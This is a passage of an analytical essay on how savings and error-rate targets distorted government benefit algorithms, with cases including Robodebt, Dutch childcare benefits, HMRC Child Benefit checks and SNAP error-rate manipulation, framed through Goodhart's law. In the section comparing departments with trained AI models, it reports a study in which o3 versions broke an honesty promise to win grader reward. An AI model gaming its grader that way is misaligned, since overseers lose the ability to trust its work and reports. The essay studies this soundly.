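- a programme in Illinois that assigns people to health plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes
- the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child welfare
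- a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County
- a Washington State programme for young people leaving foster care.

He assessed each system at two or more points in its history, tied to events such as a new law, an audit or a court ruling. Using 52 documents, he coded six parameters at each of the 14 time points, for a total of 84 codes.

| Parameter | More supportive | More controlling |
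|---|---|---|
| Declared and actual function | The system does what officials announced | It does the opposite |
| Appeals | Effective, and the state bears the cost of errors | Absent or a formality |
| Legal basis | Depends on the law's purpose | Depends on the law's purpose |
| Human oversight | A person decides, with the system's help | A person reviews the output, or nobody does |
| Main performance measure | People reached, harm prevented | Money saved, violations detected |
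| Cost of false positives | The state pays | The recipient pays |

Dedyaev argues that these systems work like a ratchet. Ordinary politics pushes them towards control, and it takes a court, a new law or a public scandal to push them back. Within a single budget year, an agency can report the money it saved or the violations it detected, and politicians can take credit for the results. It is much harder to take credit for a crisis that never happened. Automation adds to the pressure, because a caseworker can make an exception for one person, but softening a rule in software means changing the system.

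Three of the six systems moved towards control. In Michigan, a system that officials had presented as a help to claimants was used to accuse them, and appeals became practically inaccessible. New York made an emergency fraud tool permanent and extended it to another programme. Illinois wrote its assignment of health plans into law, and people who don't choose a plan within 90 days generally have to keep the one the algorithm picked. Allegheny's system stayed much the same, and those in Los Angeles and Washington did not move towards control.

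The systems' function, appeals and legal basis changed, but human oversight and the burden of false positives mostly stayed the same. Officials had usually chosen who would bear that burden by the time they launched a system, which limits what a later savings target could have done. Dedyaev considers that choice decisive.

His main evidence that reversal is difficult comes from Michigan. He contrasts the single administrative decision that started the automatic accusations with nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement. But Michigan stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, less than two years after it began. The later court cases and settlement show how long people had to fight for compensation, not how long it took to stop the accusations.

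Allegheny is also a difficult case for the ratchet. Dedyaev writes that nine years of outside scrutiny didn't change any of its six parameters, but that the achievements presented to the public shifted towards supportive ones in the tool's second phase. The main performance measure is one of those parameters, so this looks like a move towards support that nobody forced, unless the move was too small to change the parameter's coded value.

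Dedyaev acknowledges several limits. He did all the coding himself, and there are more records where a system caused a conflict, so he may have missed quiet changes elsewhere. An important experiment in Los Angeles was still unpublished. He also chose the six cases for their roles in testing his theory, so they can't be used to estimate how common the drift is.

His tests of other explanations are uneven. He is right that party politics explains the cases poorly, because systems in states run by the same party developed differently. When he tests whether crises cause the drift, he describes the New York and Michigan systems as products of the pandemic, but he lists Michigan's as dating from 2013. When he compares types of supplier, he counts New York's system as developed in-house, but Route Fifty's *UI modernization, identity verification limit state fraud loss* (2023) reports that the state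 built fraud detection tools with Google.

The larger problem is that none of the six parameters records whether an agency had a savings target. The closest is the main performance measure, which shows what officials present as successes. The study is therefore better evidence that officials like to take credit for savings than that a savings target changed a model.

### New York's $36 billion

Dedyaev's clearest example of such credit is a claim about fraud in New York's unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Roberta Reardon, the state's labor commissioner, told a legislative budget hearing on 31 January 2022 that her investigators had prevented more than $36 billion from reaching criminals. Early in the pandemic, the New York State Department of Labor had put the figure at just over $1 billion. The department raised it to $5.5 billion in its 2021 budget testimony, where it credited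 artificial intelligence among other tools, and Newsday later published a total of $12.3 billion.

| Date | Fraud prevented, according to the department | Fraudulent claims identified | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | over $1 billion | 42,200 | about $24,000 |
| 2021 budget hearing | over $5.5 billion | 425,000 | about $13,000 |
| Later in 2021 | over $12.3 billion | 1.1 million | about $11,000 |
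| January 2022 | over $36 billion | not given | – |

At $11,000 a claim, $36 billion would mean more than three million fraudulent claims in a state where 4.8 million people received benefits. Between the last two dates, the amount the department said it had prevented rose by about $24 billion, while the benefits it had paid rose by about $23 billion. These figures could be right, since criminals were filing claims in bulk with stolen identities. But the total depends heavily on an assumption about how many weeks each fraudster would have collected benefits.

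New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the state's unemployment system and couldn't confirm the $36 billion figure. According to his office's press release, *DiNapoli* (2022), the department had no documents to support the figure and refused to give auditors the data to make their own estimate. It also couldn't say how many fraudulent claims it had paid before detecting them. Newsday quoted the auditors' complaint that the missing proof had limited the "scope and depth" of their conclusions.

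Estimates of the fraud that got through also differ widely. The comptroller put it at about $11 billion for the year to March 2021 alone, by applying the fraud rate in the ordinary unemployment programme to all payments, including temporary federal ones that were probably riskier. In March 2023 Reardon told legislators that the department had identified $4 billion in stolen benefits over the whole pandemic, or 3.8% of what it paid. Her figure covers only the fraud that the department found, not the total. InsuranceNewsNet's *State cracks down on pandemic unemployment fraud* reported that by late 2022 investigators with an upgraded detection system were on pace to uncover $110 million that year.

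These claims support only part of Dedyaev's argument. He writes that officials in New York and Michigan didn't publicise figures about support, in which he includes the number of people reached. Yet just before citing the $36 billion, Reardon told the same hearing that her department had delivered about $104 billion to 4.8 million people, and payments like these are as easy to count as savings.

The department didn't count the harm of its mistakes. In February 2021 it introduced an online identity check called ID.me, which the company had said in a 2018 report would be harder for older people, people on lower incomes and recent migrants. The comptroller found that the department kept no record of which applicants had trouble with the check, and he recommended collecting that data. By July 2024 the department had made some progress on this, according to NYPPL's *New York State Comptroller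 DiNapoli releases recently completed audits* (2024). It had implemented two of his six recommendations in full and three in part.

New York has also been unusually harsh towards people it overpaid, though it often had little to gain. New York Focus' *New York’s Labor Department Wants Your Unemployment Benefits Back* reports that the state found fraud in nearly two-thirds of the overpayments of state-funded benefits it recorded from 2020 to 2023, a rate five times the national average. It waived repayment in only 3% of state and federal cases, compared with 28% in Massachusetts and 34% in Texas. The department demanded nearly $30,000 from one woman who spoke little English and hadn't reported a few hours of part-time work because a neighbour told her she didn't need to. A judge accepted that this was an honest mistake, but the commissioner's office appealed and won.

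Most of these cases involved federal pandemic benefits, so the repayments went to the federal government. That counts against the idea that New York was strict because it needed the money. The department says it follows the law as written and as courts and the appeals board have interpreted it. New York's statute doesn't define wilful misrepresentation, and the state can find fraud even when someone believed their answers were true.

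### The Dutch balance has moved both ways

Dutch social insurance has shifted back and forth between strictness and leniency, according to *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025). If enforcement worked strictly like a ratchet, shifts toward leniency would be rare. The paper draws on documents and interviews with experts on the two national agencies that pay benefits such as unemployment insurance and state pensions. Both agencies have to serve people and also police them, work efficiently while paying attention to individual circumstances, and treat people equally while finding solutions that fit each person.

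How an agency balances these duties depends on the politics of the time. In the early 2010s, agencies emphasised efficiency and fighting fraud, which Segeren and colleagues consider instrumental in the childcare benefits scandal. By the early 2020s, the scandal had shifted the emphasis towards care and service. Efficiency has since become more important again, this time because of staff shortages and enthusiasm for AI. According to the public register entry *Risk-oriented prioritisation* (2025), one of the agencies, UWV, has used a new algorithm since November 2025 to assess whether signals about a claimant need more investigation. This change alone doesn't show that UWV has become harsher.

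The pattern fits a weaker version of Dedyaev's argument. It took a scandal that brought down a cabinet to move the agencies towards service, whereas ordinary pressures seem to have been enough to move them back towards efficiency. But Segeren and colleagues were describing how algorithms could cause harm, and didn't measure whether either shift changed how many people the agencies wrongly investigated.

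### What else could explain the harm?

Strict law is the best alternative explanation for the Dutch childcare debts. The Council of State, which heard parents' appeals, accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019. In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), the court's judges admitted that they had held on to the rule for too long and apologised. They had valued a uniform reading of the law because it treated everyone alike, but it prevented a fair result when a parent had made a small mistake. From about 2015 they were reviewing government decisions more critically in other areas, such as gas extraction and the closure of homes, but not in these cases. If the court had required proportionate repayments in 2011, the department could have kept its business case and still done far less damage.

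The same explanation works worst for Australia, where the government kept averaging incomes even though the law didn't allow it.

A shortage of skilled staff best explains the failure of Britain's Child Benefit checks, since HMRC dropped the early payroll check when it couldn't get experienced workers in time. The target may still have mattered, because HMRC could have waited for those workers if it hadn't counted on savings in the first year. Staff shortage explains very little in Australia, where the department had officers who knew how to check a mismatch and was short of them only because the savings plan called for far more checks than they could do by hand.

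Poor software accounts for much of what went wrong in New York. Officials had known since 2010 that the unemployment system was out of date. When claims surged in 2020, the department overrode controls against improper payments to get money out, and it introduced ID.me only after people had made about 80% of the claims. But the old system explains the money lost to fraud better than it explains the harsh treatment of honest claimants. Poor software is also a weak explanation for the Dutch debts, because even a perfect system would have produced the same demands for a full year's allowance if officials had programmed it to apply the all-or-nothing rule.

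Biased data are a more convincing explanation for the harm in Rotterdam, which trained its model only on people the city had already investigated. They are the least convincing explanation in France, where the fund used random checks and single parents were still over-represented among the highest scores. Better sampling can't correct this over-representation, because it results from the kind of overpayment the fund chose to look for.

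Finally, some of the fraud was real, and any government would have had to pursue it. In New York, again the clearest case, the estimated fraud rate in the ordinary unemployment programme rose from 4.5% in the year before the pandemic to 17.6% two years later. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) cites a federal estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits nationwide, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. She attributes most of today's benefit fraud to organised criminals who use stolen identities, not to ordinary claimants.

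Real fraud can still lead a government to punish the wrong people. After a large fraud scheme in Minnesota, Gilman writes, the Trump administration froze child care and welfare funding in other states that had no connection to it. The Dutch government likewise responded to fraud by a Bulgarian gang with measures that hit parents unconnected to the gang. Fraud explains the harm least well in Michigan, because the state withdrew 93% of the accusations its computer had made alone. Gilman applies that rate to all of the roughly 40,000 accusations, which is too high, since reviewers upheld about half of the staff-assisted findings they had checked by May 2017. The existence of some fraud can justify checking claims, but it doesn't explain why Michigan declared people guilty before anyone had checked.

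## In what sense were these objectives misspecified?

A target can do harm even if the goal was well specified. If a government meets a financial target but makes thousands of false accusations in the process, it may have used the wrong measure, overlooked the harm, or accepted the false accusations in order to get the money.

The poor-proxy reading, as we can call it, is that ministers wanted correct payments and the agency pursued a measurable stand-in, such as money recovered. The two usually rise together, because correcting an overpayment brings money in. They diverge if the agency can collect from people who owe nothing, or if the easiest errors to find aren't the important ones. The American tax audits fit this reading, because the IRS's job is to collect tax, and a measure based on unpaid dollars would have served that job better than one that counted any error.

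Under the missing-cost reading, the target is reasonable but nobody counts *h*, the harm to wrongly flagged people. The first rollout of Britain's Child Benefit checks saved £60 million gross and suspended the payments of 14,156 families with correct claims. The harm would have had to average more than £4,200 per family to outweigh the savings, so counting it probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme. But counting it would have given HMRC a reason to run the payroll check before suspending anyone. If losing the benefit for a few weeks did even £200 of harm to each of the 5,327 families an earlier check would have spared, checking late did more than £1 million of harm in total, and HMRC's accounts included none of it.

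Under the intended-result reading, the system did what the politicians in charge of it wanted, and the conflict is between them and the law or the public. US immigration detention is the clearest case. The president ordered an end to releases and the software stopped recommending release, so from his point of view nothing was misspecified. A goal can also count as misspecified if the people who set it answer to others who didn't want the results, but those others may disagree with each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) face the same difficulty in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They call an AI system misaligned if it pursues something other than the welfare of the relevant humans, including those it affects. But they accept that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about values, so some people will always find the result misaligned with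 their own values.

### What those in charge did when they learned of the harm

How those in charge react helps to tell these readings apart. If they picked a poor proxy, they are likely to want to change the measure. If they overlooked a cost, they are likely to keep the goal but add protections. If they got what they intended, they are likely to defend the system until a court or an election stops them.

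If a scheme met its target and still did harm, the target is suspect. If it also missed its target, bad forecasting or bad management explains at least part of what went wrong.

| Case | Reaction to the harm | Result by its own measure | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax credit audits | Cut postal audits, tested new ways to select returns | Missed: about 27% of payments improper in 2014, against a limit of 10% | Poor proxy |
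| UK Child Benefit | Paused, then asked for evidence before suspending payments | Profitable, but below the first-year forecast | Missing cost |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Kept the all-or-nothing rule for five years after officials proposed softening it, later paid compensation | Unclear | Intended result, later disowned |
| Australia, Robodebt | Extended the scheme, kept averaging until 2019 | Missed: net loss of A$565 million | Mixed |
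| French family benefits | Changed the inputs, kept the label | Met: €323.7 million of fraud detected, against a goal of €310 million | Intended result |
| US immigration detention | Moved from individual scores to broad categories | Met: releases of low-risk people in New York fell from 47% to 3% | Intended result |

Robodebt is the hardest case to classify because it lost money, and a government that only wanted money should have dropped it. However, the Australian government counted the savings in its budget before collecting them, which helped its plan for a balanced budget whether or not the money ever arrived. Promised savings were a poor proxy for money recovered, which was already a poor proxy for correct payments.

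Whether the objective was misspecified also depends on the date. The ministers who approved Robodebt in 2015 had received a false assurance about how it would work, so we can't say they intended to create debts by averaging income. That excuse is much weaker for decisions made after the press reports and tribunal ruling of early 2017.

This test has weaknesses. "Those in charge" may disagree, as in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wanted a milder rule and officials at Social Affairs opposed it. A correction can also have little to do with the harm. The British benefits department, for instance, said it retrained the advances model because of wasted money. And a government that pays compensation may regret the scandal rather than the policy.

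### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law was originally narrower. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down when policymakers start relying on it as a means of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group under this name, and note that several often operate at once.

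In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise:

measure = goal + noise

Selecting cases that score high on a measure also selects for noise that raises the score. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case 100 points above average on the measure is expected to be only 50 points above average on the goal.

HMRC's travel records show how strong this effect can be. In the pilot, the rule wrongly flagged 1,938 of the 200,000 sampled claimants, or about 1%. But few people had actually moved abroad, so these claimants made up 46% of the matches HMRC investigated. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this problem. An agency can allow for it, though, by checking a second source before it acts, as HMRC did with payroll records.

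The *extremal* variant occurs when pressure on the measure pushes it beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt. Robodebt is the closest of the government cases, though none is a clean example. The department had experience with about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, then based its forecast on 866,857 mismatches. But the department was moving towards less suspicious files, not more extreme ones, and it removed the officers' check at the same time.

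In the *causal* variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, which teaches the students nothing. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule had a similar effect on money recovered. Much of the money the tax authority reclaimed under the rule had not been paid in error, so by the time the ministries wanted €25 million a year back, the sum recovered had become a much worse measure of how many payments were wrong. However, the authority hadn't adopted the rule to meet that target, since the rule was older.

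The damage from pursuing a measure in place of a goal depends on how large the gap between them can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on how often very large gaps occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). The all-or-nothing rule made large gaps far more common, because a missing signature could cost a parent a whole year's allowance. The comparison is loose, since their proof concerns a measure that someone pushes indefinitely and a year's allowance has an upper limit.

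The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own aims. One type is the cobra effect, named after a probably invented story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The best example among public benefits comes from American food assistance.

### How American states lowered their error rates

The federal government has always paid for the benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, while the states decide who gets them and how much. Every year, state reviewers recheck a random sample of cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of those. The error rate is the sum of all overpayments and underpayments above a small minimum, divided by the total benefits paid. For years, states with the lowest or most improved rates got federal bonuses, and those with persistently high rates could face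 penalties.

The sample was random, but the reviewers worked for the states whose money depended on the result. For a September 2015 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states. In all eight, it found that consultants or review committees had helped to remove errors from the sample instead of preventing them in the caseload. The review ended if the reviewer found the case correct, but if the reviewer found an error, staff looked for something to offset it. In one case they considered more payslips than usual and averaged the income over a longer period, which reduced the error from $91 to $74. Income averaging also distorted results in Australia, where it created false debts.

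In the seven states that hired consultants, reported error rates fell by an average of 55% between the year before and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The federal agency that runs the programme objected that the auditors hadn't documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that the drops came right after the consultants arrived and that they had found no evidence that training or better computer systems were responsible. Officials in two states said they had hired a consultant to keep up with the states that already had one.

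Virginia's social services department later admitted much of this. According to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, a consultant trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. Reviewers who couldn't were told to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. They told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity, but a manager pressured and intimidated them into using the methods anyway. Wisconsin, Texas, Louisiana, Alaska, Florida, Mississippi and Tennessee also settled. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* puts the total recovered at more than $67 million, including money from the consultant. Tennessee's settlement, unlike Virginia's, rests only on allegations.

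The problem went well beyond eight states. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that federal reviews found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, so the government couldn't calculate a national error rate for 2015. The official rate for 2013 was 3.2%, the lowest in the programme's history. *SNAP's new cost share requirement is a blunt but necessary tool*, from the conservative think tank AEI, gives an average of 6.6% for 2017 to 2019, after the government tightened its controls. Some of that increase may be real, but much of it probably comes from better measurement.

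### The 2025 law raises the stakes

Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. They had totalled $48 million that year, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. In 2025 it attached far more money to the same error rate. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, states have to pay part of the benefits themselves from October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) sets out the terms and how many states fall into each band on their 2025 rates:

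| Error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | 0% at first, because payments start later | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

AEI estimates that states will owe nearly $11 billion if their rates don't improve, more than 200 times the last year's bonuses. There is a reasonable case for some cost sharing, because states make the decisions while the federal government paid for all of the resulting mistakes, and the national error rate was 10.62% in 2025. But the law also creates new ways for states to do well on the measure without paying people more accurately.

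The oddest rule is the payment delay for states with very high error rates. A state with a 13% error rate has to pay 15% of the cost of its benefits in the first year, while a state at 14% pays nothing that year. FRAC, an anti-hunger group, argues that this gives states a perverse incentive to keep their rates high, though they can use the delay only once. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, which had reached a settlement over its error data, now has the highest rate in the country, at more than 23%, and so qualifies for the delay.

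A lot of money will also depend on chance. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, calculate that the 95% confidence interval around a state's rate typically spans about 4.4 percentage points, while the middle bands are only 2 points wide. On its 2023 figures, California would have had a 52% chance of owing nothing and a 48% chance of owing 15% of its benefits, or more than $2 billion. This is the regressional variant again, since a state in a low-cost band may just have had a lucky sample. The older penalties, which still exist, allow for this by using the lower end of the interval.

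The most worrying incentive is to turn away eligible people. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error. Suppose a state pays $100 million to households with steady incomes, 4% of it in error, and $20 million to households with changing wages, 30% of it in error. Its error rate is 8.3%, so it owes 10% of $120 million, or $12 million. If it drops half the households with changing wages, even though they qualify for food aid, its error rate falls to 6.4% and it owes 5% of $110 million, or $5.5 million.

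Risk models could make this easier. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) uses data from 2017 to 2023 to predict which cases contain payment errors, aiming to help states lower their rates without disrupting food aid. A state could use such predictions to help people with complicated incomes fill in their forms or to decide whom to burden with extra paperwork, and no one could tell from the error rate which it had done. Bauer and Schanzenbach expect some states to make it harder for eligible people to enrol.

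*Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026, the leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress released a farm bill that would delay the start of the states' payments until the 2030 fiscal year. Congress hadn't passed the bill when the deal was announced, and The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years* reports that dozens of Republican lawmakers oppose the concession. The rules about what counts as an error are separate from the cost sharing that the bill would delay.

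### The terms a target leaves out

The Australian government told a department to save A$1.1 billion but didn't specify that the money should come only from people who owed it, because people take that condition for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economics of contracts to explain why such gaps are normal. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts can't, because people don't foresee every situation, writing them all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas may not mention rotten peas, but the buyer can still refuse them because law and custom supply the missing term.

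Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in the rewards they give AI systems for much the same reasons. They therefore consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and propose research into AI that can fill the gaps as people do.

The comparison with contracts helps explain what Australia lost when it dropped its manual check. A compliance officer who phoned a recipient and asked for payslips supplied the missing requirement that the person actually owe the money. The averaging program followed only the rules its designers had written. Courts can also fill gaps in a contract, and tribunal rulings could have done the same here, but the department applied each ruling only to the person who had won it.

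Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party to a contract may not mention a missing term because doing so would reveal something to the other side. Mark Withnell did something like this when he removed every reference to averaging from the minister's brief.

A gap can also be sensible if the parties expect someone with better information to fill it later. When Virginia's legislature asked its sentencing commission to find more offenders who posed "no significant risk", it left the commission to define the phrase using reconviction data.

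Politicians have their own reasons to leave terms out of an objective. A minister can promise to be hard on fraud and fair to honest people without saying how many honest people may lose their payments for each fraud found. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that machine learning makes this harder because it requires explicit objectives, which may expose implicit trade-offs. Philadelphia's probation officials might never have put a number on their error trade-off if the researchers building the model hadn't pressed them for one.

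The person who states a model's objective may be a statistician, and the minister may never see it. Virginia's points threshold and the French fund's €600 minimum both implied trade-offs that nobody seems to have spelled out, and the brief that ministers approved for Robodebt left out the simple arithmetic the scheme relied on. Someone has to choose a number for a model, but politicians see the trade-off only if that person works out what the number means for the people affected and tells them.

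### Departments and trained AI models

Researchers have found a tendency in AI models that resembles what the American states did with their error rates. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, would reward. Each copy then got a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the behaviour depend much more on what the documents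 said the grader rewarded. Virginia's food assistance reviewers also produced what the scoring rewarded, but they did so only after a manager threatened them, and they knew it was wrong and said so.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the right thing. This makes the problem hard to detect, and government figures have the same limitation. Robodebt's reported hit rate of 80%, for instance, would have looked the same whether people owed the money or had merely failed to prove that they didn't.

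The comparison works less well for the optimiser, which in these cases was largely an organisation. Officials could detect and respond to a savings target, but the risk models could not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents bring their own aims to a job, while an AI system in principle starts with the goal its designer sets, although conflicts can arise if that goal is wrong.

An organisation is harder than a model to correct by changing the measure alone, because its staff also care about their careers, their colleagues and the law. Officials may also help to set their own target, as they do at the British benefits department, whereas the o3 versions played no part in setting what their training rewarded.

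Officials can also know what a target leaves out. Serena Wilson accepted that the legal advice against Robodebt was unequivocal, and later misled the Ombudsman. A badly worded target explains the pressure on such officials, but it doesn't excuse what they did knowing what it left out.

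## Which safeguards keep a target from taking over a model?

The simplest safeguard is to set no financial target. Testifying to a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry in 2020, Mark Rutte agreed with Piet Hein Donner, who had chaired the government's advisory committee on benefits, that an organisation should never be given a sum to recover from fraud if it must make up any shortfall from the rest of its budget. Rutte said such a target "creates an additional institutional interest". An agency with that target needs to find fraud to protect its budget, whether or not there is any.

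Nobody has tested this safeguard in isolation. The Dutch business case ended in 2019, the same year the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, so we can't tell what ending the business case achieved by itself.

Britain, by contrast, includes savings in the budget forecast before the checks take place. This may still comply with Rutte's rule in a narrow sense, since there is no sign that HMRC must cover a shortfall from its own budget. But a forecast can create pressure without such a penalty. In September, HMRC's chief executive told the chair of the Treasury Committee that the Child Benefit checks would save less than the £350 million estimated in the Autumn Budget of 2024 (Marks, 2026). He wrote that HMRC was working with the Home Office to revise the process "in order to mitigate this reduction". One proposal is to search a longer period of travel records for parents who may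 have left the country.

Officials are considering flagging people for older absences. HMRC would exclude absences from before the family's claim began and avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Searching further back may well find real overpayments, but the reason Marks gave was a shortfall against the savings forecast. Marks cited no new evidence that older absences are a good sign of emigration.

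### A month to reply

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with the steps in a different order. According to the National Audit Office, staff now check whether claimants are still working in Britain before they contact anyone. They then write to the remaining claimants, who have a month to reply while payments continue. If a claimant doesn't answer, HMRC suspends the benefit and waits another month before deciding.

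HMRC also made it easier to prove a correct claim. The first form has 15 questions instead of up to 73, and claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records in the match. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, which is sensible because 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the first rollout proved eligible.

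The month's notice costs HMRC only about £117 for a one-child family whose claim turns out to be wrong. If HMRC had given this notice in the first rollout, and all 9,300 incorrect claims had been for one child, the extra payments would have come to about £1.1 million. That is less than 2% of the £60 million the rollout saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover the extra payments.

HMRC also capped new enquiries at 50 a week at first, then 100 a week from the second half of April. By the time the first rollout stopped, HMRC had been opening more than 5,000 a week. A cap limits how many people a mistake can affect before anyone notices it, regardless of how many enquiries are needed to meet the savings forecast. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters.

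But HMRC couldn't keep the cap and still meet its forecast, which assumed about 75,000 incorrect claims over five years. If half of all enquiries find one, HMRC has to open about 580 a week. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries since March. At 100 a week, it would have opened only about 2,100, so it must have raised the cap by then. Marks wrote that the checks had moved into normal operation after HMRC gained assurance that the changes were working.

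There is still little evidence for that assurance. HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new cases, and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compared this with 39% in the first rollout, but the closed cases behind that figure include the families whom the late payroll check cleared. Without them, the first rollout's rate was also about half. The payroll check alone could explain the whole improvement, and there is no evidence yet that the other changes to case selection affected the rate. The rate may also change as more cases close. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

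The hit rate is a poor test of the new process because it doesn't measure *h*, the harm to a wrongly flagged person. Half the families HMRC writes to may have correct claims, but those families now keep their benefit if they reply in time. That lowers *h* even if the model is no better at choosing whom to check.

### Stating the accepted risk

The National Audit Office advised HMRC to state how much risk it is willing to accept in such checks, so that staff can apply the same standard everywhere. It also told HMRC to measure claimants' experience alongside the money, and to reassess the risks, costs and benefits if it can't get the staff it planned for.

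Before the first rollout, HMRC's equality assessment estimated that the eligible claimants affected by the checks would make up less than 1% of all Child Benefit recipients and would face a small administrative burden. The rollout stayed within that percentage, as the 14,156 affected families with correct claims were about 0.2% of the 6.9 million who receive the benefit. But the percentage is small because the checks flagged very few recipients. A more useful limit would compare correct and incorrect claims among the people HMRC acts against. The first rollout suspended about 16 correct claims for every ten incorrect ones. HMRC could, for example, set a limit of one for every ten.

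Marks accepted all the auditor's recommendations, but his update gave no such limit. Its figures covered cases opened and closed, eligibility and money, but not how long families waited or how many wrongly lost payments under the new process. Only ten weeks had passed since the audit, so HMRC may still produce those figures. Mulder, an official at the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs, told the 2020 inquiry that the problems would have been visible if the government had evaluated the childcare law after five years on how it treated people, and not only on efficiency.

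### When a mistake means unneeded help

Under a proposal in Washington State, young people whom a model wrongly flagged as likely to become homeless would be offered help. The Washington State Department of Social and Health Services (2015) studied 1,213 young people who had left foster care, 335 of whom became homeless within a year. It built a score from traits such as frequent school moves, criminal convictions and earlier homelessness, and proposed referring anyone who scored at least 0.30 for support.

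That cut-off would have flagged 481 people, including 225 of the 335 who became homeless. The other 256 would have received an offer they didn't need, and the score would have missed 110 people who needed one. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had too little data to test it on people whose records they hadn't used to build it.

They wrote that a cut-off of 0.30 "minimizes both false positives and false negatives". No cut-off can do that, because lowering it finds more of the people who will become homeless but also flags more of those who won't. Under the threshold formula, a cut-off of 0.30 implies that missing a young person who will become homeless is about 2.3 times as bad as making an unneeded offer. Many people would consider it much worse than that and so choose a lower cut-off. They can argue for one because the department published the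 cut-off and its consequences.

The score also rises if a young person is Black. Dutch officials got into trouble for using nationality in a similar way, but their model selected people for checks, while Washington's would select them for help. That difference doesn't settle whether a state should use race at all. The researchers noted that race might stand in for things they couldn't measure, such as housing discrimination.

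Washington's legislature also wrote the supportive aim into law. In 2018 it required a plan to stop young people leaving state care from becoming homeless, and in 2022 it created a team to help them find housing. Under *RCW 43.216.205*, that help should come as soon as possible, particularly for young people with risk factors. The *Youth & Young Adult Housing Response Team Annual Report 2024* (2024), from the state's Department of Children, Youth, and Families (DCYF), records 74 referrals to the team in the 2024 fiscal year. Homelessness after leaving state care fell by 5% between 2017 and 2021, before the team existed, and DCYF says it is unclear whether policy caused the fall.

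Even here, an error doesn't affect only the state. Waiting lists for longer-term places run to months or even a year, so a false positive, which gives a place to someone who would have managed without it, may leave another young person in a shelter, just as a false negative would.

### Los Angeles and the 71% figure

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to find people who are about to lose their homes, including many who would never ask for help. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* that the model ranks people who have recently used county services. Staff contact a random selection from the high-risk list and offer them four to six months of support, including an average of $6,469 for rent, debts or other needs. With administration, the program costs a little over $12,000 per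 household.

People on the list have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless, according to LAist, a local news outlet, so roughly three-quarters of the help goes to people who would have kept their homes anyway. That error rate would be alarming in a model used to stop people's benefits, but here an error transfers some money from the county to a family.

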